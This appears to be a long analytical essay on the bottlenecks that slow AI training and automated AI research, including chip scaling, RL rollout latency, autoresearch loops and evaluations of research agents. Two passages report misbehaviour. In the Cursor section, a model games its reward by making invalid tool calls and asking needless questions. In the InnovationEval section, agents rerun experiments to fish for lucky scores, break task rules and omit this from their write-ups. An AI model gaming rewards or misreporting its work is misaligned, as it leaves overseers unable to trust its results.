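|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.61 | | |
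| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | |
| 4,096 | 4.83 | 3.09 | |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.53 |
| 10,240 | | | 1.38 |

With the GB200, increasing the number of chips from 512 to 2,048 made training 3.5 times faster, but the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192, made it only 1.4 times faster. Over the whole range, 16 times as many chips made training 8.3 times faster, so the same training used almost twice as much chip time. The four training times roughly fit a fixed 1.7 minutes plus a remainder that halves each time the number of chips doubles. The fixed part may include overheads that would hardly matter in a run of several months.

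Other entries also scale well at first, then gain less from additional chips. Training on NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, was 3.9 times faster with 1,024 chips than with 256. Google reports 96 percent scaling efficiency for up to 4,096 of its Ironwood chips. NVIDIA reports 85 percent efficiency when going from 512 to 5,120 chips on a test with Llama 3.1 405B.

These tests confirm that adding chips brings diminishing returns, and that the point where this happens depends on the task. In the November round, a reinforcement learning test gained much less from extra chips than the DeepSeek test did. Hardwareluxx suggests that this is due less to the chips than to how well that kind of training can be divided among them, or to the communication between them. The tests can't show how many chips a full frontier run could use, because the critical batch size grows with the amount of data, so a full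 run should be able to use many more chips efficiently.

### Faster chips

Faster chips avoid some of these losses because they shorten each step without dividing it among more chips. Most comparisons of chip generations come from companies that sell or rent the chips. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Rubin performs up to twice as well as the GB300 in the MLPerf tests. The published times support this for the DeepSeek test, where 256 Rubin chips took 16.1 minutes and 256 GB300s at Google took 32.0 minutes. CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA chips, reports that Rubin was 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 on the same test, but MLCommons has not verified that comparison. NVIDIA also claims that the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as chips from the earlier H100 generation.

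Some of these gains come from using less precise numbers. AMD reports a 3.5-fold speed-up in just over a year on a test that adapts an existing Llama model. It credits a new chip, better software and a switch to a 4-bit number format. Chip designers can't cut precision many more times, because four bits already allow only 16 values.

Faster arithmetic also does little to reduce the delays behind the latency wall. Wafer-scale machines, such as those made by the American company Cerebras, are designed to reduce them. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, then connect the chips with cables and circuit boards. A wafer-scale machine keeps the wafer whole, so signals between its processors travel only a short distance on the same piece of silicon. This should help most when a model's training fits on one wafer. Larger runs need many wafers, and the connections between them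 can become a bottleneck again.

Developers have mostly used faster chips to train larger models in the same time, as the comparison of Grok 3 with GPT-4 suggests. One reason is that doubling chip speed doubles the compute from a run of any given length, so the best run length under the formula stays the same. Competition is another reason, since a company that used faster chips only to shorten training would have no better model than it had last year.

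Faster chips shorten the wait only for experiments that stay the same size. If researchers double the size of a test to keep up with larger frontier models, and their chips also become twice as fast, the test takes as long as before.

### Faster software, including software written by AI

Better software can shorten a run on the same chips. During the training of Llama 3, Meta's H100s ran at about 40 percent of their theoretical maximum speed at 16-bit precision. Running at the maximum would have cut the 67 days of calculation to 27. No real run reaches the maximum, so the achievable saving is smaller unless the developer also reduces the precision or the amount of computation.

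Models that run inefficiently on the chips have more to gain from optimization. *FastFold* (2022) cut the training time of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, from 11 days to 67 hours. *ScaleFold* (2024) later cut the first phase of AlphaFold's training to 10 hours. AlphaFold spent much of its time on many small operations, and both projects merged some of them so that the chips moved less data and started fewer separate tasks. Large language models spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, which already run much more efficiently.

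Mature systems still improve. Between June and November 2026, the time for 8,192 GB300s on the DeepSeek test fell from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes, a 1.3-fold speed-up. Hardwareluxx puts the software gains on unchanged hardware at about 20 percent for AMD and 20 to 85 percent for NVIDIA, depending on the test. It adds that coding agents now help tune kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. The figures do not separate the agents' contribution from that of human engineers.

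One result from a frontier developer isolates AI's contribution. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and improves them through repeated testing, had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which is less than a day in a 90-day run. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time. To shorten a run substantially, an agent would have to speed up many such kernels, along with the communication between chips.

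AI-written kernels have a larger effect on the work before a run. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system of agents that writes, tests and tunes kernels for several kinds of chips, including Meta's own. The company uses it mainly for models that recommend content and advertisements. According to the paper, the system's kernels perform about as well as those written by human experts and take hours instead of weeks to develop. A laboratory with such a system could move to a new chip or try an unusual network design without waiting weeks for efficient code.

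## Reinforcement learning on long tasks: OpenAI Five and after

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so long tasks can make training slow. In one complete attempt, called a rollout, an agent repairing a large program may read files, edit code and run tests for an hour before the repair can be scored. With more chips, a laboratory can run thousands of rollouts side by side, but each one still takes an hour.

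In the simplest form of this training, the model completes a batch of rollouts, the trainer updates the weights, and the updated model starts the next batch. This gives

minimum time = number of dependent updates × length of the rollouts waited for

Over 1,000 updates, waiting for rollouts takes about 42 days if each rollout lasts one hour and about 417 days if each lasts ten, not counting the time for the updates themselves. Each update has to wait for the slowest rollout in its batch to finish.

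Coding agents released in 2026 finish typical benchmark tasks much sooner. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives average times of 6.7 minutes for Composer 2.5, a model from the code-editor company Cursor, and 17.7 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. At 17.7 minutes per rollout, 1,000 updates would take 12 days. If an agent were learning to do AI research and each rollout included training a small model for a day, 1,000 updates would take almost three years. A faster agent would write its code sooner but would still have to wait for the small model to train.

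### OpenAI Five's ten-month run

OpenAI faced this problem in 2018 with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose about 20,000 actions in each one. OpenAI ran the games at half their normal speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, which raised throughput but doubled the time each game took.

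A rollout could take up to two hours, so a trainer that waited for whole games could have made only one update every two hours, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) note in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a later run, their system produced about 54,000 successive versions of the model in 42 days, which would have taken 12 years at two hours per version.

The system avoided the wait by learning from unfinished games. The machines sent their data after every 34 seconds of play, and the trainer used these fragments while the game continued. It could learn from a fragment because OpenAI also rewarded events during the game, such as collecting resources, and part of the network estimated how well the rest of the game would go. A half-finished attempt provides much less to learn from when a task produces no score until the end.

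Data from a long rollout can also be out of date by the time the trainer uses it. Early in the project, the machines sent data only after a game ended, and by then the model had often gone through thousands of optimizer steps. Updates based on such old data were often useless or even harmful. In small-scale tests, training slowed significantly when the data was about eight versions, or only a few minutes, behind the model. The final system aimed for a lag of no more than one version.

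Extra machines also shortened training, but with diminishing returns. Early in training, using eight times as many machines and batches eight times as large brought the agent to a given level of skill about 2.5 times as fast.

The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Epoch's table lists it as 296 days, but the system trained for only 180 of them because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. OpenAI estimates that it played about 45,000 years of Dota in that time. On 13 April it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned.

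### Surgery and Rerun

During those ten months, Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with different rules, and OpenAI added game features and enlarged the network from 43 million to 158 million parameters. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the developers carried the trained weights over into the changed system. They called this "surgery" and did it successfully more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

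When the developers add neurons to a layer of the network, they set the weights from the new neurons to the next layer to zero, so the larger network at first produces exactly the same outputs as the old one. Training then changes these weights if the new neurons are useful. The same method works for giving the model new information about the game. It did not work for doubling the size of the network's memory, so the developers instead used random weights small enough not to cause a noticeable loss of skill.

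Changes to the rules or the available actions needed more care. When OpenAI first let the model control the buyback action, which a fixed script had controlled in earlier versions, the model used it badly. It then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which every player misused buyback. The developers therefore started such changes in a few games and gradually extended them to all games.

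To check how much time surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a new model from scratch, using the final code and rules. It called this run Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Elapsed time | 296 days | 55 days |
| Training compute (Rerun = 1) | about 5 | 1 |
| Changes along the way | over 20 surgeries | four training settings adjusted |
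| Result | beat the world champions 2–0 | won over 98 percent of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Berner and colleagues calculate that 20 restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison, because without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also let them test features that matter only to a skilled player, such as rarely used items. A model trained from scratch would have needed weeks before such a test was informative.

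Surgery led to a weaker final model. OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, which was still improving when OpenAI ended it. Many attempts at surgery also failed. Surgery could not remove most parts of the network, so the model kept obsolete inputs, which the developers had fixed at constant values.

Rerun took only 55 days because it used code and settings that OpenAI had developed during the first run, so OpenAI could not have saved time by starting with Rerun. The two runs together took just over a year. A laboratory with automated researchers could also test changes on a model as it trains, then retrain once from scratch to get the best result. This would avoid most restarts, but the final run would still take its full time.

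### Asynchronous training of language models

Language model rollouts take very different amounts of time. In synchronous training, where every update waits for the whole batch, chips that have finished their share can sit idle while the last few rollouts continue. According to *Seer* (2025), this final phase can take nearly 50 percent of total rollout time. Removing it would therefore make rollouts at most about twice as fast.

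In asynchronous training, the trainer updates the model with whatever data is ready while slower rollouts continue. If it makes four updates during each rollout, 1,000 updates take a quarter of the time, but the data from a rollout is about four updates old when it arrives. The table shows how long 1,000 updates take:

| Rollout length | One update per rollout | 4 updates per rollout | 16 updates per rollout |
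|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | 10 days | 2.6 days |
| 10 hours | 417 days | 104 days | 26 days |
| 24 hours | 1,000 days | 250 days | 63 days |

The minimum time now depends on how old the data can be before the model learns badly from it. More chips don't raise that limit, but better training methods might. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes earlier work that made old rollouts useful by adjusting the size of the updates and reducing their noise.

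The paper also separates the lag that builds up while a rollout is running from the lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Throwing away the oldest data would remove too many of the harder problems, because their rollouts take longer. The paper's method, PACE, counts all the waiting time but gives less weight to the running time if the model has changed little since the rollout began. In the paper's tests, PACE reached its best result in 2 hours and 54 minutes, sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training. A run that peaks in under three hours contains no ten-hour rollouts, so this is weak evidence about very long tasks.

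Another approach is to interrupt long rollouts at each update and continue them with the new weights. *DORA* (2026) argues that existing asynchronous methods either add work for the system or compromise the training algorithm. Its system keeps several versions of the model running at once, so a long rollout can continue while the trainer keeps updating the model. This keeps the chips busy, but data from the longest rollouts still arrives late.

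According to *Seer*, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it gives better and more stable results. The paper suggests speeding up the slowest rollouts with speculative decoding, in which a process that uses less compute drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them. This avoids training on data from older versions of the model. Speculative decoding shortens only the time spent generating tokens, so it would help little with a rollout spent mostly waiting for software tests or a small training run.

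### Learning from users every five hours

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, while people are using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new version for any loss of ability, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes only about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

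Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. The improved version's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These are the company's own figures, and the gains are modest improvements to a model that was already good. At five hours each, 1,000 such updates made one after another would take about 208 days.

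The cycle depends on users reacting quickly. Most now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cursor would then get fewer responses, though each would be more informative because the user could judge finished work.

Frequent updates also give the model many chances to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also avoided risky edits by asking users unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Problems like these limit how much of the cycle a company can safely leave unsupervised.

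### Altering a trained model

Cursor also saves time by starting from a model that another company has already pretrained. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

*Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, a recent *Nature* paper, describes a way to change part of a trained model's design. Developers choose the set of tokens a model will read before pretraining begins. Most models read these tokens rather than individual letters, which makes tasks such as spelling harder. A model can instead read bytes, the units in which computers store text, roughly one per letter. Developers have mostly trained such models from scratch.

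The paper's method, byteification, keeps the core of an existing model and adds small modules that read bytes and group them into pieces the core can use. The conversion takes less than one percent of the usual training, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news release from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved. The newsletter AI Central reports 49.1 billion tokens of additional training. If the same percentage held for a 90-day frontier run, the conversion would take less than a day on the same chips.

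The researchers converted three families of open models, including Olmo 3, whose converted version is Bolmo. On tasks such as spelling and reversing words, Bolmo scored 78.1 and Olmo 3 scored 54.3, according to 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news article *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*. The converted models were slightly worse at writing working code on the first attempt. Graphcore Research's review of the method, *Bolmo*, also notes some loss of general performance. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reports that Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, while a comparable token-based model writes 150. At that speed, generating the text in every later rollout would take 20 percent longer, though Ai2 says that grouping more bytes together can make the model faster.

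Byteification is good evidence that some changes to a model's design don't require new pretraining. But the researchers have tested it only on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and it leaves the core network in place, so a new core design might still require a new pretraining run. As with surgery, a laboratory also wouldn't know whether a model trained from scratch with the new design would be better.

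### How long testing takes

Testing an agent on a day-long task takes at least a day, even when many tasks run in parallel. If such tests fill the whole testing day in the ten-day research cycle described at the beginning, six of the ten days stay the same length however fast the researchers work, and the maximum speedup falls from 2 times to 1.67 times.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent only a few hours.

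To test a model, METR runs it six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total. This should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, some tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious results for cheating. Better equipment and automated checks could remove much of this delay, though testing would still take at least as long as the agent's longest run.

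Building harder tests is a separate problem. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) explains that it has only about 230 tasks, with the shortest taking one second and the longest taking between 20 and 30 hours. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show the limit of its ability.

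METR needs new tasks to fix this, because running the same tests for longer would not work. For most new tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and records how long the successful attempts take. Timing a task that takes a person a month therefore takes at least a month, unless METR estimates the time instead, as it does for some tasks.

Most of this work can happen in parallel if there is enough money. METR (2026) calculates that measuring a time horizon at 99 percent reliability would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. For 100-hour tasks, one human attempt at each would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of work for one person. Three hundred experts working at the same time would finish in two and a half 40-hour weeks.

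In a 2025 talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR's Joel Becker said that if time horizons kept doubling, building and checking long enough tasks would eventually take longer than the time between evaluations. He expected the work to remain feasible in the near term but to become harder over the next two or three years. METR posted its warning about the 16-hour limit the following May.

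A company that only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need to know how long tasks take people. It can give both models the same tasks and compare the results, as long as the tasks are hard enough that neither model solves them all. Automated researchers could help write the tasks, though someone would still have to check that each is solvable and fairly scored. The company can prepare these tests while a model is training, so preparing them delays research only if they aren't ready in time. Running them on the finished model always adds to the wait.

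## Automated research with five-minute experiments

Some research questions need only short training runs, so a laboratory working on them can avoid most of the waiting. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small open-source project in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, so the agent can run about a hundred overnight.

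### How autoresearch works

The project has three important files. One prepares the training data and scores the trained model, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model's design, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent can change anything in it. The last holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not see during training. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Counting per byte makes the score independent of how a model divides text into tokens.

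In each cycle, the agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent saves the change and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the best version so far. According to the website Garry's List, which quotes Karpathy's announcement, the fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model, for example, may learn more from each optimizer step, but it completes fewer steps in five minutes.

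In one of Karpathy's first runs, the agent found about 20 improvements, according to the team behind SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on clusters. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, by 11 percent. Karpathy called them real but not yet novel or groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments, such as new optimizer settings. The agent also changed the random seed, which determines things like the model's starting weights. Any improvement from a new seed is due to luck and may vanish in the next run.

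Even with such short experiments, the agent spends most of its time waiting. SkyPilot describes a typical cycle as 30 seconds of editing, five minutes of training, and 30 seconds of reading the result and planning. Training therefore takes five-sixths of the cycle. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast agent would speed up the loop by a factor of only 1.2, from ten experiments per hour to twelve.

Most experiments fail. When the software company Red Hat (2026) ran autoresearch on its own platform without human intervention, the agent kept 29 of 198 changes, about one in seven, and improved validation loss by 2.3 percent.

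### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

The SkyPilot team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for eight hours. The only account of this run comes from the team, which was promoting its tool. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and improved the score from 1.003 to 0.974. The team estimates that an agent with one GPU would have taken about 72 hours, nine times as long, to reach the same score.

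The estimate comes from a simulation. At ten experiments per hour, 700 experiments take 70 hours, so the simulation apparently runs roughly the same experiments one by one on a single GPU. A real agent with one GPU would have seen each result before choosing the next experiment, and might have needed fewer experiments. The faster run also used more GPU time. Sixteen GPUs for eight hours is 128 GPU-hours, nearly 80 percent more than the 72 in the simulated run. The GPU time cost up to $260, compared with about $9 for the agent.

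With one GPU, the agent has to search by hill climbing, where it tries one change, keeps it if it helps, and then tries another. With 16 GPUs, it can test 10 to 13 variants at once. For example, it can test all twelve combinations of three values of one setting and four of another, which shows whether two changes work better together than separately.

The agent used one such wave to test six model widths. The results immediately showed that wider models did better, up to twice the original width. Testing the six in sequence would have taken 30 minutes of training instead of five. SkyPilot suggests that an agent running one experiment at a time might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and given up on the idea.

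The gains shrank quickly as the search went on:

| What the agent varied | Experiments | Score at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings such as batch size | 1–200 | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| Model width | 200–420 | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| Settings for the wider model | 420–560 | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| Optimizer settings | 560–700 | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Combinations of the final settings | 700–910 | 0.974 | under 0.0001 |

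Three-quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments. These figures fit poorly with the team's claim that widening the model helped more than all the optimizer tuning combined. The team concludes that further progress would have required new ideas for the model's design or longer training runs.

Some of the later improvement may be due to faster hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were the faster H200s. The agent noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 better on an H200, because the chip completed more optimizer steps in five minutes. That difference is larger than the improvement in any row after the first. The 0.975 in the third row came from an H200, so if the 0.977 before it came from an H100, the faster chip alone could explain the gain.

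Modal, which rents out computing power, reports a similar run on a contest called Parameter Golf. In 15 hours, Claude Code ran 113 experiments using 238 GPU-hours and finished the main training runs five times faster than a single workstation would have. In both runs, extra chips saved days of waiting because the agent could specify many useful experiments in advance.

### Breadth against depth

A laboratory with many chips can test more variants at once, but each additional variant helps less. Suppose each trial changes a model's score by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. On average, the best of ten trials is then about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Going from ten trials to 10,000 takes a thousand times as much compute but yields only 2.5 times the gain, because large improvements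 are rare.

Successive rounds can do much better. The table assumes that each round starts from the previous winner and that all gains add up.

| Rounds | Trials per round | Total gain (standard deviations) | Training time at five minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 9.3 | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 15.4 | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 1 | 39.9 | 8.3 hours |

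The last row corresponds to autoresearch on one GPU, where the agent keeps a change only if it helps. A hundred trials run in sequence gain 16 times as much as a hundred run at once, but take 100 times as long. If each round took five days instead of five minutes, ten rounds would take 50 days and a hundred would take more than 16 months.

The calculation assumes that improvements are as easy to find in the tenth round as in the first, which was clearly not true in SkyPilot's run. If the possible gains shrink by 20 percent each round, ten rounds of ten trials reach 6.9 standard deviations instead of 15.4. If the gains halve each round, the total is 3.1, less than a single sweep of 10,000 trials achieves. A laboratory therefore loses little by searching broadly once the easy improvements are gone, unless an earlier result opens a new line of research.

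The table's comparison is also unfair to parallel sweeps because it assumes a team keeps only the best of 100 variants. If all gains added up, the team could combine all of the roughly 50 changes that helped. It would then gain 39.9 standard deviations, as much as from 100 trials in sequence, after one parallel round and one more run to check the combination. So experiments need to run in sequence only when changes interfere with one another, or when researchers can't think of the next change until they have seen the last result.

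Changes interfere with each other often enough to matter. For example, two changes may fix the same problem, so the second adds nothing once the first is in place. Just 20 settings with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, so the agent eventually has to use earlier results to decide which ones to test.

A larger sweep also makes it more likely that the top-scoring change won by luck. Scores vary between runs of the same code, so if a team tests 100 changes that do nothing, the best will still look like an improvement. The team can check whether the gain is real by repeating the winning run with different random seeds, but that adds another round of waiting.

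The same problem affects the claims for ASI-ARCH, a 2025 system that searches for new neural network designs. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, about 11 per experiment, which would have taken a single GPU more than two years. Its developers reported 106 designs that outperformed earlier ones and compared the result to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. But with so many trials, some designs that are no better than the old ones will score higher by chance. The count is convincing only if the designs keep their lead in repeated runs and in larger models.

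### Stopping poor runs early

Many bad variants look bad long before a run ends. Successive halving uses this to save compute. It starts many runs, stops the worse half after a short time, lets the rest run twice as long, and repeats until one is left.

Suppose a team has 64 variants, and a full run takes 64 minutes on one GPU. Running all of them to the end takes 4,096 GPU-minutes. With successive halving, the team trains all 64 for one minute, then continues the best 32 to two minutes, the best 16 to four, and so on, until only one variant trains for the full 64 minutes. This takes 256 GPU-minutes, a sixteenth as much.

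How much time this saves depends on the number of chips:

| GPUs | All 64 variants run to the end | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 hours | 96 minutes |
| 64 | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |

With four GPUs, the team was mostly waiting for a free one, so using less compute gets it the answer much sooner. With 64 GPUs, successive halving saves no time, because the winner still has to finish its run. To save time as well as compute, the team would have to pick the winner before any run had finished and start the next round from it.

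Early scores can also be misleading. A variant that learns slowly at first may turn out to be the best, but successive halving would discard it. The SkyPilot agent ran into this problem when it tested how far to lower the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's updates) by the end of training. One value sometimes beat another on the H100s but always lost on the H200s. SkyPilot attributes this to the H200s completing roughly 9 percent more steps in five minutes. If such a small difference in training can reverse a ranking, early scores are not a reliable way to choose between nearly equal variants.

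To address this, the agent decided on its own to screen ten or more ideas at a time on the H100s, then repeat the two or three best on the H200s. This kept the first test cheap and reduced the risk of choosing the wrong winner, but added a second five-minute wait.

### Does insight come one step at a time?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that the most important part of research can't be done in parallel. It accepts that many agents can share routine work, such as tuning settings or testing how a method scales. But it says new network designs and new theories require a chain of insights, and researchers must understand each one before they can reach the next. According to the paper, adding more agents would not speed up this chain, although faster thinking would. If such insights make up a tenth of scientific work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from adding agents to ten times.

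The paper gives little evidence for this claim. Its mathematical model describes how much human effort a task requires, and its simulations only work out the consequences of the model's assumptions. Neither tests whether insights have to come one after another. The success of parallel autoresearch doesn't refute the claim either, because the paper counts tuning as routine work.

Even if each insight depends on the one before it, more agents could still find each one faster. If 100 agents look for the next idea in different places, the first to succeed can tell the others, and all of them can move on to the next step. But Trammell points out that this works only if the agents don't repeat one another's plans. So the paper is probably right that parallel work has limits, but wrong that additional agents don't help.

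The paper also suggests that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could produce a year's worth of insights in a few days. That could be true if the insights require only thought or five-minute experiments, but not if some of them depend on long training runs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how improvements to training accumulate. Contestants try to train a copy of GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes in May 2025, over 21 successive records, each on average about 13 percent faster than the one before.

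Training time can't explain why these improvements took 11 months. Running all 21 record-setting programs one after another would take less than 16 hours. Failed attempts added more training time, but contestants could work on different ideas at the same time. They must have spent most of the 11 months finding ideas, writing code or doing other things. An automated researcher that found the same ideas quickly could in principle have gone through the whole sequence in days.

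The competition is also only limited evidence for serial insight. Each record built on the code of the previous one, but contestants didn't necessarily need the previous idea to think of the next. A new optimizer called Muon, less precise number formats and more efficient versions of attention all helped set records, and people could have discovered them in a different order. Muon later proved useful in much larger models.

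Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned the competition into a test for AI agents with 19 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes scores 0.5. Agents can work without help or receive hints, which range from pseudocode to a short paper describing the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested agents built on four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. Since the runs took only minutes, the difficulty was turning a description into working code.

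Those models are now well out of date, and the evidence on newer agents is mixed. In NanoGPT-Bench, a related test summarised by the link collection Backlist, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress that people had made over months. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reports that its agents beat its human baseline on the speedrun. The results may differ because the tests compare agents with different human achievements.

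### When agents have time to spare

The autoresearch loop works because a five-minute run shows whether a change helped. In two recent tests, agents worked on harder problems with much more time and compute, and had to choose their own experiments.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for four months. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

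Neither model found a method that came close to SDPO. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15 percent when compared at equal wall-clock time and without the gains from breaking the task's rules. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had learned in training.

When they stopped making progress, both agents wasted some of their compute repeating nearly identical runs until random variation, which also affects large sweeps, produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such results carefully, which reduces the time that automation saves.

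Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so they no longer had to invent the method. Even so, GPT-6 Astra, which achieved the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one human method, and they might do better or worse against another.

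Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer open-ended research questions. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. They received $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

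The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Lack of time was not the main problem. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model use, each around 40 percent of the budget. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early. Both had abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten of the 144 hours, after testing promising ideas on small or artificial datasets. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts at the agents' request and found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats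 when they should have run better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the research team, adds that the team is known for being sceptical of rapid self-improvement. The co-authors disagreed about the cause of the failures. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had settled on an approach too early and could no longer make use of criticism.

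Another recent test, FrontierML, supports the same conclusion. It gives agents 12 hours and H100 GPUs to work on 25 machine learning problems, and they must design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell below the target. The short time limit may have contributed to this result.

In InnovationEval and the study by Kirgis and colleagues, poor judgement limited the agents more than lack of time did. Faster training would have given them more results to misread or ignore. With better judgement, they would have recognised poor datasets and lucky runs, and so needed fewer experiments to reach a sound conclusion.

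Waiting for runs may take up a larger share of agents' work as they improve, because an agent that could reliably choose its own experiments would make fewer mistakes and think for less time between runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. These are the company's own estimates, and success varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

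## Small proxy runs and what they miss at large scale

A laboratory can often find out whether a change would help a frontier model by trying it on much smaller models. These tests, called proxy runs, take hours or days instead of three months, but they are reliable only if small models respond to the change as large ones do.

### Fitting a scaling law

Developers usually train a ladder of small models, each with several times the compute of the one before, and fit a curve to the results. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this common form:

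L(C) = A / C^α + E

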